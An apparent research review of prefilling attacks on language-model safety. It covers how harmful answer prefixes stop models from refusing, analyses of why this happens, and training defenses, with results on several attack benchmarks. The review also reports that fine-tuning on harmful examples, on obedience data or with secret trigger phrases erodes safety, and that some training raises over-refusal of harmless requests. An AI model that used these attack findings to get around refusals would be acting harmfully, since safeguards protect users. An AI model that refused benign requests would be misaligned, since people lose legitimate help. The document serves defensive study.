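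Saturation limits the published figures in the same way. Most of the open models in the deep sweep are already below 10% at 25 tokens, so a comparison at 500 tokens mainly shows that they have all failed. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, R(20) and R(40) are nearly equal, so reporting both adds almost nothing. Llama3-Instruct stays at 96% throughout C2-Eval, so its half-recovery length is unknown. A paper should report it as "more than 80 tokens" rather than omit it or substitute the longest length tested.

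The half-recovery length is also unstable when a recovery curve levels off near half its starting value. If we use 100% minus the ASR as a proxy for recovery, the fitted curve for Llama-2-7B-Chat reaches half its starting value at about 7.8 tokens. That fit has the ASR leveling off at 57.2%. If the ASR leveled off at 62% instead, the half-recovery length would be 6.2 tokens, and at 52% it would be 12.2. Both limits are within the 95% confidence interval for the 40-token measurement. If the ASR leveled off at 49%, recovery would never fall by half.

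No single summary avoids all of these problems. The half-recovery length describes how soon the model starts to fail and the tail level describes how completely it fails, so the two together are more informative than either alone.

### Choosing the lengths to test

Most of the change happens in the first 25 tokens, so most of the tested lengths should be there. After that, each length can be a fixed multiple of the previous one, because ten extra tokens matter far more after a 10-token prefix than after a 1,000-token one. A reasonable grid would be

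0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600

Testing these 16 lengths on 330 requests, with 20 continuations per request at each length, requires 105,600 continuations. Testing every 25 tokens from 0 to 2,500 would take 101 lengths and 666,600 continuations, and would still test nothing between 0 and 25. Qi and colleagues double the length at each step, which is efficient, but they only cover 5 to 40 tokens. C2-Eval spaces its lengths evenly from 10 to 80 tokens, so it misses the steepest part of many curves.

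The results are easier to read with prefix length k on a logarithmic axis and k = 0 plotted separately, because zero has no logarithm. One- and two-token prefixes seldom carry harmful meaning, and their results may depend on the particular opening word, so taking prefixes from several harmful answers per request is especially useful at these lengths.

The longest prefix should depend on the length of the harmful answers. If the shortest answer has 400 tokens, stopping at 200 leaves at least half of every answer unwritten. The flat part of a curve should include at least three prefix lengths spanning a factor of four or more, such as 50, 100 and 200 tokens, to support the claim that the curve has levelled off. The apparent plateau for Llama-2-7B-Chat is based on two prefix lengths that differ by a factor of two.

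A model whose curve falls as slowly as Claude Sonnet 4's may need more points between 25 and 200 tokens than this grid provides. A small pilot at 0, 5, 25, 100 and 500 tokens would show where the curve is steepest, and the tester could then add lengths there. The pilot should use different requests from the final test. Otherwise, the tester would add lengths around any chance dip in the pilot, and the same dip would then appear in the results as a real feature.

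## Why does a longer harmful start make refusal less likely?

Language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, and shallow safety training does little to change this once a harmful answer has begun. Researchers have proposed several explanations and have looked inside models to find out whether a model still has the information it needs to refuse after a harmful prefix.

### How each token changes the odds

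An invented example shows why length could matter. Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request always ends in either refusal or compliance, and the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of refusal. Suppose also that each token of the harmful prefix is three times as likely in an answer that complies as in one that ends up refusing. Each token then divides the odds by three:

odds of refusal after k tokens = 99 / 3ᵏ

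The probability of refusal falls from 99% without a prefix to 92% after two tokens, 55% after four, 12% after six and 1.5% after eight.

Safety training could improve recovery by raising the starting odds of refusal. Shallow training mostly does this, but even a tenfold increase would offset only about two more tokens of prefix. Training could also make a harmful start weaker evidence that the answer will comply. If each token divided the odds by 1.1 instead of 3, the probability of refusal would fall to 50% after about 48 tokens instead of about four.

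In real answers, some tokens are much more informative than others about whether the answer is a refusal. The opening words probably matter most, because few refusals begin by agreeing to help.

### What the training examples leave out

Ordinary refusal examples pair a harmful request with a complete refusal, so they give the model no practice at refusing after a harmful start, and its behaviour there depends on how well it generalises. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers leaves a similar gap because a model that already refuses from the first word rarely produces a harmful start to recover from. *Any-Depth Alignment* adds that training on harmless instructions rewards smooth continuation, which works against abrupt refusals partway through an answer.

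Missing examples can't be the whole explanation, because the worse answer in a direct preference optimisation (DPO) pair is often a full harmful one. The model is therefore trained on harmful text well beyond the opening, yet the later parts of harmful answers don't become much less likely.

### Autoregressive consistency

One possible explanation is that a model learns very little from tokens it already predicts well. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the gradient in an ordinary training step pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. For example, a refusal's first token with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99, while a later token with a probability of 0.98 gets a push of 0.02.

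*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* develops this idea formally. It calls a pretrained model autoregressively consistent on a set of texts if the model becomes almost certain of each next token once enough of the text is in place. More precisely, for every text and every ε > 0, there must be a position t_c such that

P(next token | text so far) > 1 − ε at every position after t_c

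The paper assumes that this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety-training data. It defines shallow training much as Qi and colleagues do.

Two propositions connect these definitions. The first says that when a model is almost certain of the next token, small changes to its weights barely change its prediction. The size of the gradient of the predicted probabilities is less than

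C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to its weights. If ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.14 × C.

The second proposition applies this to the losses used in supervised fine-tuning and DPO, showing that tokens after t_c contribute little to either gradient. This includes the harmful answers in DPO, where training lowers the probability of the opening much more than that of the rest. A theorem extends the result to repeated training steps. The first step hardly changes the late predictions, so they remain nearly certain, and the next step hardly changes them either.

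The assumption of near-certainty is very strong. The paper measured next-token probabilities in the pretrained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off. But the paper reports probabilities of only about 0.5 and calls its evidence a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption.

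At 0.5, the bound is empty. The factor √(2ε) limits a quantity that can't exceed 0.5 for any probability distribution, so the bound adds information only if ε is below 1/8, which requires next-token probabilities above 87.5%. A token with a probability of 0.5 also still gets half the maximum push. In a 50-token refusal, 45 later tokens at that level would receive a combined push of 22.5, compared with at most 5 for the first five tokens. (The pushes can point in different directions, so this isn't the size of the total gradient.)

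The intuition may still be right even though the theorem doesn't apply at these probabilities. Much of the uncertainty late in a refusal is about wording, such as which of two synonyms comes next. Training on those tokens could change the model's style without teaching it anything about when to refuse.

The definition also doesn't say how early t_c must come, so any finite answer can satisfy it with t_c at the end. The claim that only a few tokens matter therefore rests on the measured probabilities. And the theorem requires training steps to shrink as their number grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total, while real safety training may move them further.

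### Harmful text inside a refusal

If models tend to continue whatever they have just read, harmful text should also lead them to comply when it appears in the middle of an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tested this by cutting refusals off at a random point and adding the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B.

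The paper also gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training on ordinary refusals and harmless instructions, then compared the two positions:

| Harmful tokens | ASR, harmful text at the start | ASR, harmful text after part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% |

The columns differ by no more than the variation between runs. Starting with a refusal did not measurably protect the model, even after extra refusal training.

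This result is hard to explain if the first few words settle the rest of the answer. It also shows a flaw in the odds example, where the words of a refusal should have raised the odds of refusing enough to offset some harmful tokens. Recent text seems to outweigh earlier text, so a longer harmful prefix may make refusal less likely partly because it puts more harmful text between the request and the next token.

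### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow training to weak gradients, but they explain the weakness by a token's position instead of its predictability. They argue that the signal from later tokens is diluted because those tokens depend on a longer context. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so weights that affect them receive contributions from many parts of the loss.

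The second argument is weaker than it sounds. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, uses the same weights for early and late tokens. Also, the early tokens in supervised training come from the example, so the loss on later tokens doesn't directly teach the model to choose better early ones.

The evidence from Bach and colleagues is mostly indirect. They count what they call base-favoured tokens, which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 at the start of the answer and 35 from position 15 onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. They interpret the later base-favoured tokens as signs of incomplete safety learning.

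Such tokens exist whenever two models make different predictions, because each model's probabilities must add up to 1. They become less common later in the answer, even though learning is least complete there according to the theory. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. The comparison used the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and the chat version of Llama 3, which come from different releases, so safety training may not account for all the differences.

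An intervention supports this more directly. At each step, the researchers compared the two models' scores for every token and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the difference. With four-token prefixes, this cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method exaggerates existing differences, so training must have made the model's predictions after a harmful start safer, but not by enough. However, four tokens is a very short prefix, and a low ASR doesn't show that the model refused.

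Bach and colleagues then built a similar penalty into training. They tested Qwen3-8B on 384 AdvBench requests, prefilling its responses with the benchmark's complying openings. Harmful responses fell from 369 (96.1%) to 63 (16.4%). The gain varied between models, and Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%.

In a separate experiment, they repaired models after fine-tuning on harmless instructions had weakened their safety training. Their method lowered the attack success rate under prefilling to 44.5%, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for three other methods. The rate before fine-tuning was 47.4%, so the repair roughly restored the original resistance.

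These improvements don't establish that weak gradients caused the problem. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the new method reduced the attack success rate from 23.0% to 0.5%, but training on recovery examples reached 0.8% without targeting base-favoured tokens. Applying the same penalty to an equal number of other tokens would show whether the choice of tokens matters.

### Does the model still represent the request as harmful?

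A harmful prefix might prevent refusal by removing or obscuring information about harm inside the model, or the information might remain but no longer lead to a refusal. Kwon investigated this in four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using a linear probe to classify harmfulness. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. It was trained on harmful AdvBench requests and harmless instructions.

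On every model, the probe scored the harmful request higher than the harmless one in at least 99% of random pairs. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the average score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered after a short agreeing prefix, 0.966 for those it refused without one, and 0.055 for harmless instructions. The model therefore complied with requests that it clearly represented internally as harmful.

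The probe reads a position before the prefix, and the model's internal state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. The reading must therefore be the same with or without a prefix, as Kwon acknowledges. The experiment shows that information about harm was available to the model, but it does not measure harm recognition during the attack or show what happened to that information once the answer began.

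The probe may also have partly learned the style of AdvBench. It gave an average score of only 0.49 to unsafe requests from XSTest, a benchmark with different phrasing. Safe XSTest requests that sound dangerous scored 0.21.

### Changing the model's state after the prefix

To find out what stops the refusal, Kwon changed the internal state of Qwen2.5 1.5B while it was answering. The refusal rate after the agreeing prefix was about 3%. The next table compares three interventions with controls of the same strength:

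| Intervention | Refusal rate | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the direction that the probe associates with harm | 48% | 14% |
| Adding the difference between the model's refusing and complying states | 74% | 0% |
| Blocking the first nine generated tokens' attention to the prefix | 24% | 1% |

In the first two cases, the control adds a random direction. In the third, it blocks an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt. (Attention is the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens.)

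The second result shows that the model can still refuse after the prefix if its internal state changes in the right way. Kwon calculated the difference between the two states on 260 requests and tested it on 100 others, so the effect isn't specific to the requests used in the calculation. The same method raised refusals to 69% on Phi-3-mini.

Timing mattered in all three cases. Adding the harm direction over the prefix and roughly the first seven generated tokens restored as many refusals as adding it throughout. Adding it only later restored 6%, even at double strength. Blocking attention late in the answer also had almost no effect.

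In one check, adding the harm direction at the same strength restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short agreeing opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer one. The longer opening also committed the model to a detailed answer, so the difference could be due to length, content, or both.

Kwon then blocked attention to the prefix in a pretrained Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had no safety training that a prefix could disable. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% in the control. The results for the 7B version were similar. The prefix therefore seems to work mainly because models continue the text they are given, a tendency that refusal training leaves largely in place. A harmless opening that expressed agreement but was on another subject also eliminated nearly all refusals, but the answers contained no harmful instructions.

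Safety training still had a smaller effect. When blocking attention made compliance less likely, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the pretrained model did.

These results explain only part of the failure. Even when attention to the prefix was blocked, the chat model refused just 24% of requests. Kwon ran the full set of interventions on only two small models, and refusals did not clearly return in the 7B chat model. The main experiments also used one short opening, so they can't show whether a 500-token prefix works the same way.

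### Inserting the assistant header

The header experiment in *Any-Depth Alignment* covers much longer prefixes and doesn't change the model's weights. At regular intervals, software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished answer, adds the assistant header as if a new turn were starting, and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the software stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the model continue the original answer.

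This is the method that restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusals, to over 95% on AdvBench after 500-token prefixes. The paper gives more detailed results for Gemma 2 9B, which almost never refused after prefixes of this length without the header:

| Benchmark | Refusal rate with the header inserted | Harmful answers flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.0% | 100% |
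| HEx-PHI | 79.2% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.6% | 100% |

The header made the model refuse in at most 0.6% of cases on seven benchmarks of harmless questions, and in 6.2% of cases on XSTest.

The model refused with all 500 tokens of harmful text still in its context, so those tokens hadn't removed the information or the ability it needed to refuse. The header put the model back at the start of an answer, where refusal training has its strongest effect.

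The classifier in the last column is also linear, and it was more accurate at the inserted header than a similar one reading the last token of the answer. As answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to separate at the header but harder to separate at the last token. In one example from Gemma 2, internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout the harmful answer and became active when the header appeared.

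This suggests an answer between the two possibilities. Information about harm remains in the context, but the model combines it at the header tokens, not at an ordinary answer token, in a way that leads to refusal. The classifier may partly be detecting the style of its training examples, but that concern doesn't apply to the refusals, which required no new training.

A model can represent harm at a header without refusing. In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, inserting the header restored fewer refusals, even though the classifier still flagged nearly all harmful answers.

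Kwon's probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly before the model answered, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* found the model's representations of the two kinds mixed together at that point. This apparent disagreement probably comes from the data. Kwon compared plain harmful requests with ordinary instructions, while *Any-Depth Alignment* included prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. The purpose of a disguised request may become clear only once the answer is under way.

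### What this means for R(k)

R(k) measures how often a model interrupts its own answer to refuse, without any signal that a new turn has begun. It can't be a measure of how well the model recognises harm, because Gemma 2 9B has an R(500) of 0.4% on AdvBench but refuses 90.8% of the same requests when a header follows the same prefixes.

A tester could plot R(k) alongside H(k), the share of requests that the model refuses when a header follows a prefix of length k. The gap H(k) − R(k) estimates how often the model can refuse but doesn't interrupt its answer. For Gemma at 500 tokens, the gap is about 90 percentage points. Two models with the same low R(k) could have very different H(k), and a developer might need to fix different things in each.

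H(k) would need its own controls. After a header, the model might be refusing the original request again, regardless of the text in between. Replacing the prefix with harmless text of the same length would test this. The header might also work partly by disrupting the answer. Kwon found that replacing the model's state at the start of the answer restored refusal in 100% of cases, even when the replacement state came from harmless requests. Inserting an unrelated marker instead would show how much of the effect is specific to the header.

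### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Refusal can also return after a prefix when researchers remove a small number of weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of several chat models. For each weight W, they estimated how much the loss L on those answers would rise if they set the weight to zero:

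estimated rise in loss = −W × ∂L/∂W

A large positive value means the weight helps to produce harmful answers. The researchers set the weights with the highest values to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. They removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

After this pruning, the chat models went back to refusing even when the researchers prefilled a harmful opening. The models largely kept their performance on general benchmarks, though instruction following dropped the most. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. The removed weights had therefore been helping to produce harmful answers as well as suppressing refusals.

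The pruned models could still mostly recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, which is further evidence that recognising harm and producing harmful text are separate abilities. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so the underlying knowledge had survived pruning. But pruning also made the models too cautious, and they refused more harmless questions about finance. Some of the rise in refusals under prefilling may reflect this general caution.

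In pretrained models, pruning generally couldn't reduce harmful answers as far without a larger loss of general ability. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo-3 7B through its training stages and found that harmful generation gradually became separable from other abilities. Until the DPO stage, disabling refusal largely removed this separation. They attribute the change to safety training, although they note that later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind.

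Safety training can thus reorganise the weights behind harmful answers even when the model still produces those answers after a prefix. This counts against the claim that safety training leaves the later part of an answer unaffected. It is compatible with the weaker claim that late predictions stay close to the pretrained model's, because different weights can produce similar predictions.

### Which explanations compete

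Missing examples and predictable tokens can both be part of the explanation, because the first concerns which sequences appear in the training data and the second concerns how much the model learns from each token in them. Both are also consistent with the finding that a model can represent harm without refusing, since training may never have taught it to use that information in the middle of an answer.

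The two gradient theories make different predictions about a refusal that follows 100 harmful tokens. The refusal comes late in the answer, but its first word is highly unexpected, so that word should produce a strong training signal if predictability determines the signal's strength, and a weak one if position does. Training on recovery examples changes how models behave after a harmful start, which favours the predictability theory. A more direct test would place the same refusal after 0, 50 and 500 harmful tokens and measure the gradient from its first word each time.

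Kwon found that a prefix influences chat and pretrained models in much the same way. This is in tension with the pruning study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that harmful answers depend on a more distinct set of weights in chat models. Both could be right if ordinary attention carries the prefix's influence to weights that safety training has reorganised. Blocking attention to the prefix in a pruned model would help test this.

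No one has yet shown which internal change makes a 100-token prefix more effective than a 10-token one. Repeating Kwon's attention experiment at every length on a recovery curve, with prefixes cut from the same harmful answers, could address this. If the prefix works mainly through direct attention, blocking that attention should restore refusal about equally well at every length. If blocking works less well for longer prefixes, that would suggest they also act through the text the model writes next, or through parts of the network that the experiment doesn't alter.

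## Does training on recovery examples deepen safety or only extend it to the trained lengths?

Models may fail to recover partly because their training contains no refusals after a harmful start. Developers can add recovery examples, which consist of a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. Training on these examples sharply improves recovery at the lengths they cover. Part of the gain carries over to much longer prefixes, but it shrinks with length, and a short round of ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of it.

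### How Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2

Qi and colleagues started from 256 triples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Most of the requests came from an existing collection by red-teamers (people who probe a model for failures), and none appeared in the test benchmarks. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and its altered copy wrote the harmful answers. Training then repeated these steps:

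1. Pick a triple and draw a prefix length k. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100.
2. Place the first k tokens of h after the request, and train the model to continue with r.
3. Pick harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, and train the model to give the same answers as it gave before this training began.

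The model minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

Loss = 0.2 × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ]

E is the average over examples, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the model's original answer to it. The first term shrinks as the refusal becomes more likely after the harmful prefix. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model is not trained to write them. The second term keeps ordinary behaviour from drifting. Each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, which gives the weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

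Ten passes over 256 triples give only 2,560 safety examples. About 1,280 of those have a harmful prefix, or roughly 13 for each prefix length from 1 to 100. The examples are also unnatural because the refusal can begin in the middle of a harmful sentence, which Qi and colleagues consider unlikely in human writing.

They tested the result with the same harmful prefixes as before:

| Prefix length k | ASR before recovery training | ASR after |
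|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The attack success rate fell by a factor of 13 to 18, depending on the prefix length. It still rose slightly with length, from about 9 of the 330 requests at 5 tokens to about 15 at 40 tokens, but that difference is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

The gain carried over to new requests and to prefixes from a different source, GPT-3.5. The tests don't show whether it carries over to new lengths, because every tested length lies between 1 and 100 tokens, and 60% of the training prefixes were longer than the longest test prefix. The results fit equally well with a model that has learned to refuse whenever an answer turns harmful and one that has learned to do so only within the first 100 tokens.

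After recovery training, Qi and colleagues also repeated their token-by-token comparison with the pretrained model. The two models' predictions now differed much more on the later tokens of harmful answers, so in this sense the training went deeper.

Training on recovery examples made Llama slightly less useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues call the loss marginal but give no error estimate. Because Meta's safety-training data and pipeline aren't public, they could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model, an approach they describe as suboptimal. The experiment therefore doesn't show what recovery examples would do as part of safety training from the start.

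### Refusal at every position

A recovery example shows the model one switch from harmful text to refusal. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, argue that one switch per example is too few. They first measured where in a response existing models refuse. Across 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a refusal word within the first five tokens 478 times and after that only twice. For the 70B version, the counts were 441 and two.

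Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), adds two losses together. One is the loss on recovery examples, with k drawn from the whole length of the harmful answer instead of the first 100 tokens. The other runs along the harmful answer and, at every position, trains the model to predict the word "sorry" as the next token:

Σₜ −log P("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁)

For a 200-token harmful answer, this sum provides 200 separate training signals for when to stop, compared with one from a recovery example. However, the sum teaches only the first word of a refusal, and the model must learn the rest from the other loss.

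To separate the two losses, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3-70B on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 harmless ones. The closest of their tests to prefilling presents the harmful request as plain text for the model to continue. People then judged the answers to 200 requests:

| Training | ASR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 95.0% |
| Recovery examples | 25.0% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 5.0% |
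| Both | 4.0% |

Training at every position was clearly better than recovery examples alone. Combining the two changed the outcome on only two of the 200 requests compared with training at every position alone, which is no evidence of a further gain on this test. The same ordering held for an attack that hides the request in a programming task, where recovery examples alone made no difference.

The model trained with the every-position loss also refused later in its answers, with 22.3% of responses containing a refusal word after the 30th token. A model can give harmful instructions before a late refusal, so Yuan and colleagues rescored the answers under a stricter rule that counted any harmful step as a failure. The failure rates hardly changed, which means the model almost always stopped before saying anything harmful.

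The model also stayed safe on every request when the prefix began with a refusal and then agreed to help. This matters because a model that had only learned to say "sorry" might comply once the apology was already there.

DeRTa is the natural candidate for a model that recovers at any length, because its training covers whole answers. But the main experiments don't vary prefix length, so they can't show whether the model recovers equally often at every length.

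### Preferences and restarts

Xu and colleagues trained models to prefer earlier corrections to later ones. Their dataset, C2-Syn, has six ranked answers to each of 50,000 harmful requests. The best is a complete refusal and the worst is the full harmful answer. The four ranked between them begin with the harmful answer and switch to a correction after about one, two, three or four fifths of its punctuation marks. Llama2-Chat 7B wrote the corrections, and human reviewers judged 98% of a sample of 200 successful.

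Six ranked answers per request form 15 pairs, so 50,000 requests give 750,000. The complete refusal is the preferred answer in five of the 15 pairs. A corrected answer ranks above the full harmful one in four, and an earlier correction ranks above a later one in the other six.

The models learned from these pairs by direct preference optimisation. For a preferred answer A and a worse answer B, the loss is

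−log σ( β [ log P(A | x)/P₀(A | x) − log P(B | x)/P₀(B | x) ] )

where P₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In ten of the 15 pairs, A and B begin with the same stretch of harmful text. The probability of that stretch appears in both halves of the bracket and cancels out. What remains is the choice at the point where the answers separate, so the loss makes the correction more likely relative to further harmful text. A recovery example, by contrast, raises the probability of a refusal without comparing it with any particular continuation.

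Xu and colleagues report the correction rate at ten tokens and the average over eight lengths, from which the average for 20 to 80 tokens follows:

| Model | Rate at k = 10, before | After | Average for k = 20 to 80, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 66.6% | 90.9% | 60.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.4% | 89.4% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Llama2-Chat gained more than 20 points at both short and long prefixes. Qwen2 gained about one point on prefixes longer than ten tokens, which could be noise, but it also had less room to improve. Xu and colleagues take the Qwen2 result as evidence that corrections written by one model can teach another, but the table supports that only weakly.

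These tests also stay close to the trained lengths. If punctuation is evenly spread, an 80-token answer would have corrections after about 16, 32, 48 and 64 tokens, and longer answers would have them later.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* uses a reset marker, so the model only has to produce the marker in the middle of its harmful answer and then writes its refusal at the start of a new one. Ordinary refusal training is strongest at the start of an answer, so the model may need little extra training to refuse after the reset. The model still has the hard task of recognizing mid-answer that it should stop, and its success may depend on prefix length just as an ordinary refusal does. A judge also has to read the restarted answer before counting a recovery, because a model could restart and comply again.

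### Prefixes far beyond the training range

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested recovery-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2 7B with its long harmful prefixes. These are the refusal rates for Gemma after 500 tokens:

| Benchmark | Unmodified chat model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

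The paper describes training on recovery examples as inserting a refusal within the first hundred tokens of a harmful answer. It doesn't give a separate range for the Gemma checkpoint, but if the same range applies, the test prefixes are five times as long as the longest prefix in training.

At 500 tokens, the trained Gemma refused about half the time, while the unmodified model refused about 0% to 1% of the time. If the trained model had learned to refuse only in the first 100 tokens, the two should have behaved alike. The gap is too large to be sampling error. General over-caution is also unlikely to explain it, since the trained Gemma refused slightly fewer safe but alarming-sounding requests than the original. So at least some of what the model learned applies outside the trained range.

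The same results show that refusal rates fall as the prefix gets longer. The recovery-trained Gemma refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens and an average of 56% of the time across the four benchmarks after 500. If the decline between these points were exponential, the rate would halve about every 580 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that recovery-trained models keep weakening as the prefix grows, and gives their refusal rate in the text as about 40% after 500 tokens. This is lower than Gemma's rate on any of the four benchmarks, perhaps because the average includes the Llama checkpoint.

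The paper concludes that recovery training "merely pushes the failure point deeper" and leads to an arms race, in which attackers respond with longer prefixes. This is a fair description when an attacker can insert text of any length, but it understates what the model learned. Most unmodified open models lost over 90% of their refusals within 25 prefix tokens, while the recovery-trained model kept more than half of its refusals after 500. On AdvBench, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less often after 100 tokens than the recovery-trained model did after 500.

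Part of the decline may also come from the test, which misses refusals that start after its 50-token scoring window. The longer prefixes probably also contain more harmful detail.

A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one model that differ only in the longest training prefix, say 25, 100 and 400 tokens, and plot a recovery curve for each. If the half-recovery length grew in proportion to the training range, the examples would mainly extend safety to the lengths they cover. If all three curves fell at about the same rate, the shortest examples would already have taught the model all it was going to learn from this training. The copies should see the same number of examples, since a wider range leaves fewer examples at each length.

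Another useful test would leave a gap in the training lengths. If a model trained on prefixes of 1 to 30 and 70 to 100 tokens recovered just as often at 50, it would at least have learned something that works between its trained lengths.

### What later fine-tuning removes

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose, which can quickly undo recovery training. *Any-Depth Alignment* fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on harmless Alpaca instructions. After 50 training steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefix had fallen from 90% to 10%.

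Qi and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They fine-tuned both the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and the recovery-trained version on several datasets, then measured the attack success rate:

| Further fine-tuning | Original chat model | Recovery-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School maths problems | 3.3% | 0.9% |
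| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Harmful examples with a secret trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The recovery-trained model held up better in every case, and on harmless data it lost very little. But these are rates for ordinary requests, with no harmful prefix. *Any-Depth Alignment* measured recovery after 100 harmful tokens. The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning leaves refusals at the start of an answer mostly intact and removes the newer habit of refusing in the middle. (The studies also used different models and training settings, so the contrast may not be entirely due to k.)

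A developer who retested only ordinary requests after fine-tuning would miss this loss. In the extreme case, R(0) would stay near 100% while R(100) fell by 80 points.

The Gemma model could still refuse, but it had mainly lost the tendency to interrupt itself. Inserting the assistant header into the answer still worked much better than relying on recovery training, and after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the header classifier still caught over 99% of harmful answers with 100-token prefixes.

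Harmless training rewards smooth continuation, but that can't be the full explanation, because the original recipe also used Alpaca, with four harmless examples for every safety example, and produced strong recovery. In that recipe, though, the model kept seeing recovery examples throughout training, and it had generated the harmless answers itself, so training on them changed it very little.

Each difference has a possible remedy. A developer could mix some recovery examples into any later fine-tuning, or first have the model rewrite the harmless answers in its own words. Comparing the two remedies on the same model would show which difference matters. Neither helps if someone else fine-tunes an open model and doesn't care whether it recovers.

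Qi and colleagues also added a penalty during fine-tuning for moving away from the original model's predictions, and made it much stronger for the first five tokens than for the rest. When the original chat model was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the penalty reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. Combining it with recovery training gave no consistent further benefit. These tests again used ordinary requests, and the penalty might do little for recovery after 100 tokens, since it constrains later positions much less. A developer could spread the penalty over more positions to preserve recovery, but that could make some new tasks harder to learn. When Qi and colleagues applied the strong penalty to every token, the model scored only 2.1% on school maths, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. The drop was much smaller on database queries, from 99.1% to 92.6%.

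### Costs in usefulness and over-refusal

Training a model to stop whenever it detects harm can also make it refuse harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B refused 18.8% of the safe but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest after ordinary safety training, and 64.0% after DeRTa training.

Adding 200 XSTest requests to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0%, but raised the average attack success rate over six attacks from 8.8% to 13.2%. The test used the remaining XSTest requests, so the model may have learned to recognise that benchmark's style. A separate set of borderline requests would be a better check. Still, the result suggests much of the over-refusal came from a lack of safe requests in the training data and was not an inevitable effect of recovery.

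Recovery training doesn't always increase over-refusal. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the recovery-trained Gemma refused 12.8% of safe requests on XSTest, compared with 14.0% for the original, and the two differed by at most half a point on seven ordinary benchmarks. The paper does report higher over-refusal for Llama 2, which may be why it states that recovery training often leads models to reject harmless requests at double-digit rates.

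A more specific risk is that a model refuses partway through a harmless answer, which counting refusals at the start would miss. In tests of false refusals at different depths, up to 600 tokens, recovery-trained models became less stable as answers grew longer. Each recovery curve for a trained model would be more informative alongside a second curve showing how often the model interrupts a harmless answer after k tokens, because a high R(k) is worth much less if these interruptions rise with it.

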